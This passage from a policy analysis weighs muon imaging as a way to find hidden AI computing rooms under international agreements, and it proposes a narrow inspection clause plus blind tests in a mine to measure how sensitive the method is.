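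The strongest argument against muon imaging is that a state could avoid it by putting its chips in a warehouse in another city, where no inspector would think to drill. Chip tracking or whistleblower protection could help expose computing in a warehouse or a hidden underground room, probably at lower cost. Better chips would also let a state use smaller rooms. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a hundred H100s fit in a 12 m container, and a 3 percent density error in 100 m of rock could hide a room tall enough for such a container.

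Routine surveys beneath every declared data center would therefore be hard to justify. A narrower clause would make more sense, such as one that let inspectors use muon detectors only at sites inside hills or above old mines, and at others where they had specific grounds for suspicion. The clause should set the maximum depth and number of boreholes, the length of the exposure, the data each side receives and the evidence needed for a further inspection.

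States could test the method before agreeing to such a clause. One team could choose a mine with halls at known positions, and another could search it without seeing the plans. The organisers should include some areas with no halls and publish the misses and false alarms. The results would replace the assumed 95 percent sensitivity with a measured one.
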